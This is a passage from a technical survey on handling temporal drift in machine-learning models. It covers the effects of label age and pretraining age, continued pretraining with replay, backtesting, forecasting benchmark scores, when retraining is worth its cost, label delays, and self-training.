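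The tasks come from a 2021 study by Luu and others, which showed that performance falls as the gap between fine-tuning data and test data grows. Longpre and colleagues reproduced that result and also measured the effect of pretraining. The table shows the average loss in points for each year of distance from the test data.

| Task | Labels one year further away | Pretraining one year further away |
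|---|---|---|
| News articles: publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 |
| News articles: summary | 2.91 | 0.73 |
| Tweets: political affiliation | 4.93 | 0.28 |
| Tweets: type of named entity | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Scientific papers: AI conference | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 |

On average, the age of the labels mattered about seven times as much as the age of the pretraining data, but this ratio comes mostly from three of the tasks. For scientific papers, the two effects were almost equal, so a developer who already updates the labels every year could gain about as much again from newer pretraining.

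Fine-tuning on current labels didn't make up for old pretraining. If the loss grows by the same amount each year, a model pretrained in 2016 and fine-tuned on 2022 labels would score about 2.5 points lower on 2022 data than one pretrained and fine-tuned on data from 2022. A model pretrained in 2022 and fine-tuned on 2016 labels would score about 17 points lower. A developer who can make only one of these updates would therefore usually gain more from updating the labels.

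Models pretrained in 2022 did worse than older ones on test data from the Obama years, so an older encoder may be the better choice for classifying historical documents. The drop was larger when older models were tested on newer data. Because performance fell in both directions, the results are less likely to simply reflect differences in web page quality between years, which would favour the same model on every test.

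The effect of pretraining age was much smaller in models with 20 million parameters, at 0.08 points a year. Longpre and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use subtle signs of time. Two model sizes, both small by current standards, are too few to show whether the effect keeps growing with size. The larger model was not consistently more robust to old labels. It lost 2.84 points per year of distance, compared with 2.36 for the small model, and lost less on only two of the five tasks.

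More recently, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* found that new labels also help a larger model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model from 2024, to classify software vulnerabilities by root cause. With the same number of labelled examples, choosing them all from the latest year instead of from all past years raised accuracy in the following year by an average of 2.63 points. The recent examples gave better results in every year and with every number of labels tested. This supports paying experts to label recent examples rather than older ones, but it doesn't show that developers should discard the old labels they already have, because the experiment didn't test adding old examples to the recent ones.

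Even a current model without fine-tuning can score differently on material from different years. The same researchers tested two GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, on questions about news from 2007 to 2020 and on matching citations in papers from 2012 to 2025. Scores rose from earlier to later years on the news questions and fell on the citations. All of this material predates the models' release, so the changes probably reflect the difficulty and coverage of each year more than the models' age.

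### Refreshing a model instead of replacing it

Unlabelled text is easy to get, but pretraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to update a pretrained model without starting again. Lazaridou and others (2021) showed that language models get worse on text from after their cutoff. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models on text together with its date. This improved the models' recall of facts from the training period, made their confidence about later facts more realistic, and made them efficient to update as new data arrived. The tests covered facts that change, such as a basketball player's team, and not document classification.

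The time vectors described earlier are another way to adapt a model to a new period. Most work on larger models has instead used continued pretraining, training the existing model on newer general data.

*TiC-CLIP* (2023) tests this for CLIP models, which learn from captioned images and can then classify pictures without task-specific labels. Each time a new batch of data arrives, an update method gets a fixed amount of compute. The paper compares the updated model with one trained from scratch on all the data so far, using an amount of compute that grows with each batch. The tests include 28 standard tasks and a set of tasks that change over time.

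*TiC-LM* applies the same idea to language models, with many more updates. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from a May 2013 web crawl, then updated it on 113 later crawls up to July 2024. In their larger runs, the updates added 330 billion tokens in total, or about 2.9 billion each. They chose their settings using only the first ten crawls.

For replay, *TiC-LM* gave a share α of each update to the newest crawl and divided the rest equally among the older ones. Setting α = 1/t, where t is the number of crawls so far, gives every crawl the same share. *TiC-CLIP* recommends this setting, but it had about a tenth as many updates as *TiC-LM*. By the 114th crawl, the newest crawl would get less than 1% of the update. The alternative in *TiC-LM* is to keep α at one half.

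The researchers also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights. In the "shrinking steps" versions below, the highest learning rate falls from one update to the next. The researchers compared the updated models with a series of seven models trained from scratch, about two years apart. Each figure is a model's loss minus the loss of a reference model trained on all crawls up to July 2024, averaged over older, current and later crawls. Lower is better, and a negative figure means the model did better than the reference.

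| Update policy | Older text | Current text | Later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, shrinking steps | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Half new data, half replay, shrinking steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal share for every crawl, shrinking steps | −0.003 | 0.050 | 0.166 |
| Training from scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

When half of each update was devoted to replay, continued training performed as well on older text as retraining did, and better on current and later text. It used 2.6 times fewer tokens in total, 440 billion instead of 1.16 trillion. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, prevented much less forgetting than replay, leaving a loss of 0.055 on older text.

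Two features of the comparison favour continued training. The updated model is never more than one crawl behind, while the retrained model can be almost two years old when it is tested. The final updated model had also trained on twice as many tokens as the final retrained one, because its earlier training carried over. When the researchers trained both on the same number of tokens, the updated model did worse on older text. Someone who needs an up-to-date model at all times can expect the saving, but a developer who needs a single good model now has less reason to.

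Replay made the model slightly worse on later text. The best figure, 0.145, came from training on new data alone, and the equal shares gave 0.166. In perplexity, this is the difference between 16% and 18% above the reference model. All policies therefore remained far behind on future text, and the choice between them made little difference to that. (Part of the distance comes from the early models' shorter training.)

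### Where replay helps and where it hurts

The average over the whole web hides large differences between subjects. *TiC-LM* also tests the models on forum questions and answers and on the manuals of two software libraries. The following figures are for later text only, without the shrinking steps.

| Subject | New data only | Half replay | Equal share for every crawl | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
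| Programming questions (Stack Overflow) | 0.142 | 0.158 | 0.176 | 0.146 |
| PyTorch manual | 0.175 | 0.189 | 0.238 | 0.196 |
| NumPy manual | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.041 | 0.015 |
| Mathematics questions | 0.013 | −0.011 | −0.022 | −0.022 |

Replaying older crawls hurt performance on programming questions and PyTorch but helped on mathematics and NumPy. PyTorch appeared in 2016, so replaying pages from 2013 to 2015 takes up training time without teaching the model anything about it. NumPy goes back to 1995, and the older crawls contain more about it. For mathematics, crawls from before February 2016 were the most useful. Correct proofs don't go out of date, so training on old ones doesn't reduce accuracy.

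The results for Wikipedia facts were different again. The models often did best on a given month's facts only after training on crawls from years later, even without replay. Web pages keep repeating facts long after they first appear, so training on new crawls partly substitutes for replay. This repetition also makes a crawl's date a less reliable guide to the date of what a model learns from it.

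On 22 standard tests of general ability, the differences were small. The model trained only on the crawl of May 2013 averaged 48.5. After 11 years of updates, the versions scored between 48.8 and 50.1, and a model trained from scratch on all crawls scored 50.6. A developer whose task resembles these tests would gain little from the updates, and a standard benchmark would hardly show that a model is 11 years out of date.

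The newest study, *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, compares models pretrained on all web text up to a cutoff with models pretrained on only the last five years of it. Training on the recent text usually gave lower perplexity on the following year's web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific papers from arXiv. The researchers recommend drawing fewer examples from older years rather than leaving those years out.

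They then continued pretraining each model on 1.6 million tokens of medical or scientific papers from a single year. Papers from the current year always worked better than papers from five years before. The most recent year was the best choice in every medical test, but in only 12 of 18 tests on arXiv. The order of the text may matter too. The researchers cite a 2026 study by Pilchen and others, which found that pretraining in chronological order makes a model's facts more current.

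## How should one choose when and how to update?

Developers must choose the window, the weights and the retraining schedule using past data, but how well these choices work depends on future data. The formulas for the best window require a drift rate that developers rarely know, and favouring recent data helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For a new dataset, the most direct evidence is how each policy would have performed at earlier dates.

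### Backtesting

Backtesting, a method borrowed from finance, simulates past decisions:

1. Choose a cutoff date in the past and hide everything that became available later, including late labels for older examples.
2. Train one model under each policy, using only what remains. Any tuning also has to happen at this step.
3. Test each model on the period in which it would have been in use.
4. Move the cutoff forward and repeat.
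5. Average each policy's scores over the cutoffs, choose the best policy, and apply it to all data up to the present.

The drifting mean example shows how a random validation split can lead a developer to pick the wrong window. Suppose there are ten past periods with 100 measurements each, and the drift is fast (Δ = 0.1). For the random split, the developer scores each window's estimate on held-out measurements from all ten periods. The backtest instead places cutoffs after periods 6, 7, 8 and 9 and scores each estimate on the period after the cutoff. The table gives expected squared errors, excluding the noise in the validation data, which is the same for every window.

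| Window | Random split | Backtest | True error on period 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest period | 0.295 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Last 3 periods | 0.208 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| All periods | 0.084 | 0.185 | 0.304 |

The random split ranks the windows in exactly the wrong order, and the window it selects has 15 times the error of the best one. Most of the split's held-out measurements are old, so an estimate from the middle of the archive scores best on them. The backtest ranks the windows correctly but underestimates the error of using all periods, because the archive was shorter at the earlier cutoffs.

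One bank's results suggest that the order of validation data matters. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a classifier that accepts or refuses transactions at BGL BNP Paribas, using 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years. They scored it by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The bank had tuned the model's settings on validation data that ignored time. When the settings were tuned on time-ordered data instead, the score of a model retrained every 20,000 transactions rose from 0.568 to 0.589. Retraining every 20,000 transactions rather than every 400,000 added less than 0.005. The researchers' search for settings may also have been more thorough than the bank's, so time order may not explain the whole gain.

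A backtest with a single cutoff can mislead. Madaan and colleagues chose their extrapolation step by treating the latest period as the future, and the step then did badly on later periods. Comparing many policies is also risky, because the best score is partly due to luck. Developers can guard against this by keeping the latest period out of the comparison and using it once, to test the winning policy.

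The choice of training window can depend on hindsight even when every model is trained only on past data. Simonetto and colleagues found their best window, 400,000 transactions, by comparing scores over the test period, which the bank could not have done in advance. That window scored 0.5857 and the full history 0.5841, so they conclude that training on all available data is counterproductive. On a second dataset, of loan applications, the best window's lead over the full history was only 0.0002.

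### Old test scores also go out of date

The last step of the backtest gives every cutoff the same weight, but old scores may be a poor guide to the next period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* tested this with 19 open language models (counting versions that reason before answering separately) on 12 dated datasets, including patents, biomedical questions and the paper titles from Wild-Time. The models stayed the same, and only the date of the test data changed. The researchers predicted each model's next score on each dataset from its earlier scores there. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

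| Prediction | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Straight line through past scores | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 |

Using the latest score instead of the average reduced the error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent scores more weight, did much better than the latest score on monthly data, probably because a single month has fewer test examples, which makes its score noisier. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, was best on both, but on yearly data it was only slightly better than repeating the latest score.

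Better predictions usually led to better choices between models. With yearly data, the methods that took time into account roughly halved the share of choices that scored more than two points below the best model. The plain average failed worst on paper titles, where it selected Llama 3.1 70B in all 11 test years, although Qwen3 32B with reasoning was best in ten of them. Llama had led in the early years, which still dominated the average.

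With monthly data, however, the latest score led to worse choices than the average, even though it predicted scores more accurately. If a hard month lowers every model's score by five points, a method that predicts this drop is more accurate but ranks the models no better. After the researchers removed the errors that all models shared, the latest score's advantage over the average shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3% and also chose better models. Developers who compare models should therefore judge a forecasting method by the choices it leads to.

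These results show that recent test data give a better estimate of a model's next score, which can be true even if the best model was trained on the whole archive. They don't show that training on recent data is better. Most of the test data were also older than the models. The researchers partly addressed this with LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, where using the latest monthly score reduced the error by 45%, and by 49% when they predicted only months after each model's training cutoff.

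Recent scores can also help in choosing a training policy. In the comparison of pretraining on five recent years with pretraining on everything, the policy that did better on the latest year also did better on the next one in 97% of cases. With five-year-old scores, the figure for general web text was 51%, about the same as chance. For medical and scientific papers, old scores were nearly as useful as new ones.

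### When retraining is worth its cost

Even if a new model would be more accurate, the improvement may not justify the cost of labelling, computing and checking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions a month, its error rate rises by one percentage point with each month of age, and one retraining costs as much as 500 wrong predictions. If the developer retrains every k months, the model's average age is (k − 1)/2 months, so the monthly cost is

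$$\frac{500}{k}+100\cdot\frac{k-1}{2}$$

Suppose that retraining a classifier costs as much as 500 errors, and that the classifier makes 100 more errors each month than the month before until it is retrained. The average monthly total of retraining costs and added errors, measured in errors, is then 500 for monthly retraining, 267 for every three months and 333 for every six. For a retraining cost c and a monthly increase in errors g, the best interval is about √(2c/g) months, or 3.2 here. If retraining costs four times as much, the best interval doubles.

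Real models rarely age this evenly. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, therefore predict future errors and decide again in each period. They define the total cost over T periods as

$$C=\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e(r_t,t)$$

where R is the number of retrainings, r_t the period in which the current model was trained, and e(r_t, t) its error rate in period t. The ratio α compares the cost of one retraining with the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. In the example above, it is 500/10,000, or 0.05.

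Their method, UPF, works as follows:

1. Test each past model on each later period, which fills part of a drift matrix.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts a model's error from its training period, the test period, the gap between them and how much the average inputs have recently changed.
3. Use the regression to predict the missing errors, including those of models that do not exist yet, with a range of uncertainty.
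4. Estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model.
5. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two costs, which are pessimistic estimates, and retrain if the one for retraining is lower.
6. Add the newly observed errors and repeat in the next period.

The researchers compared UPF with drift detectors, which trigger retraining when a model's inputs, labels or errors change significantly. They also compared it with CARA, an earlier method that considers costs but sets its rule only once, from past data. The results below are for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall.

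| Method | Retrainings at α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings at α = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, a drift detector | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA (cumulative version) | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

Regol and colleagues argue that drift detectors retrain far too often when retraining is expensive, because they react to change regardless of the cost. The table supports this at α = 0.9. At α = 0.1, however, ADWIN retrained far too rarely. UPF adjusted to the cost but still retrained less than half as often as the best schedule.

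UPF's lead of 0.09 over CARA at the high cost may be due to chance. Neither CARA nor the best schedule ever retrained, so they should have had the same cost on the same data, but their average costs differ by 0.10.

Over a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets. CARA had the lowest cost on the seventh, flight delays, despite the abstract's claim that UPF consistently did better on all seven. On one dataset of online reviews, UPF's lead was less than 0.1%. In a preliminary test on the yearbook portraits, Regol and colleagues found that UPF cost 14% more than the best schedule and the best version of CARA cost 86% more.

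They also derive a limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings. If training on one more period changes the error rate by at most L, the best schedule has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With eight periods, L = 0.01 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.9, so the developer should not retrain. The limit is loose. In this example, a single retraining can reduce the error rate, summed over all periods, by at most 0.20, because a model trained in period 4 has an error rate up to four percentage points lower in each of the last five periods. Retraining would therefore not be worthwhile even at α = 0.21.

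### Late labels and slow approval

The calculations so far assume that a new model is ready immediately. At the bank that Simonetto and colleagues studied, labels arrive about ten days after a transaction, and checks before deployment take another four weeks. A new model's newest training example is therefore at least 38 days old when the model is deployed. If the bank replaces the model every 30 days, that age rises to 68 days before the next replacement.

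The best score of any retraining policy in the study was 0.5909 without delays and 0.5871 with them. Simonetto and colleagues report that ignoring delays overstates by up to 39.86% how well retraining can limit the decline. This figure apparently refers to the gain over never retraining, since the scores differ by less than 1%. They estimate that a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 3,000 transactions, so the delays affected about 1,100.

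With delays, a detector that monitors the model's errors did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. When the bank could retrain at most seven times, fixed schedules did better. The delays also changed which detectors and settings best balanced accuracy and cost.

Under steady drift, a delay would make every model older by the same amount, so the best retraining interval would stay the same. A delay does more harm when conditions change back and forth, because they may have changed again before the new model is ready. This may explain the results on the electricity data, which Simonetto and colleagues also used. With the bank's delays, none of the schedules they tried beat keeping the original model. With a total delay of ten days, retraining helped only when it happened at least 12 times. In the tests by Regol and colleagues, which had no such delays, the best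 schedule at low cost raised accuracy from about 66% to 83%. A backtest that leaves out the delays could therefore lead a developer to retrain often when it would be better not to retrain.

### Updating without new human labels

Unlabelled inputs usually arrive sooner and cost less than labels. In self-training, the current classifier labels new inputs, and the developer trains the next classifier on these labels. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a version that does this one period at a time. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), the classifier for period t is

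$$h_t=\arg\min_f\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),h_{t-1}(x)\big)$$

where S_t is the set of unlabelled inputs from that period. The labels come from the previous classifier, h_{t−1}.

Suppose two classes lie at −1 and 1 on a line, a classifier separates them at 0, and both classes move 0.6 to the right each period. After one period they are at −0.4 and 1.6. The old classifier still labels them correctly, so a new one trained on those labels can move the boundary to the midpoint, 0.6. After another period the classes are at 0.2 and 2.2. The updated boundary still separates them, but the original would put both in the same class. If the classes moved 1.2 per period, the method would fail at the first step, because both classes would already be to the right of 0.

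Kumar and colleagues tried this on the yearbook portraits, using 2,000 labelled pictures from 1905 to 1935, 14,000 unlabelled ones from the following decades, and a test set from 1969 to 1973. They also tried it on handwritten digits, with labels only for the nearly upright ones and test digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
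|---|---|---|
| No update | 75.3 | 31.9 |
| Self-training on the final period only | 76.9 | 33.0 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data together | 78.9 | 38.0 |
| Self-training period by period | 83.8 | 87.9 |

The order of the data was essential here, but it made little difference in Ji and colleagues' experiments, where the developer had labels for every period. Even so, the portrait classifier stayed far below the 98% it had reached on held-out pictures from its training years.

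The method also needs regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely. The old classifier already fits every label it has produced, so without regularisation, training on those labels does little to move the boundary. In a separate comparison on the portraits, accuracy was 82.6% with regularisation and 76.5% without it.

Mistakes can accumulate, because each classifier learns from the errors of the one before. The theory by Kumar and colleagues assumes that class frequencies stay constant and that inputs move less than the margin, the distance the classifier tries to keep between its boundary and the data. Ignoring sampling noise, the loss after T updates is then at most

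$$\left(\frac{2}{1-m}\right)^{T+1}\alpha_0$$

where α₀ is the initial loss and m the movement per period as a share of the margin. With an initial loss of 1% and m = 0.2, the bound is 39% after three updates and 98% after four. Results can be much better than this, but the researchers also constructed cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially. Frequent updates keep each movement small but provide more opportunities for errors to build up.

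Self-training also needs the examples themselves to change gradually, not only their proportions. In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly rotating digits with a mixture of upright and strongly rotated ones, and gradually increased the share of rotated digits. Self-training period by period then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as using the final period alone. New malware families could cause the same problem, since a family may be unfamiliar from its first appearance even if it spreads slowly.

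Retraining a detector on its own labels can work well when drift is slow and gradual. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) report in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* that doing this weekly reduced the share of harmful prompts a detector missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Like time vectors, self-training cannot correct for concept drift that does not change the inputs. The classifier would still look perfectly accurate when measured against its own labels, so the developer needs at least a small sample of recent human-labelled examples to notice the drift.
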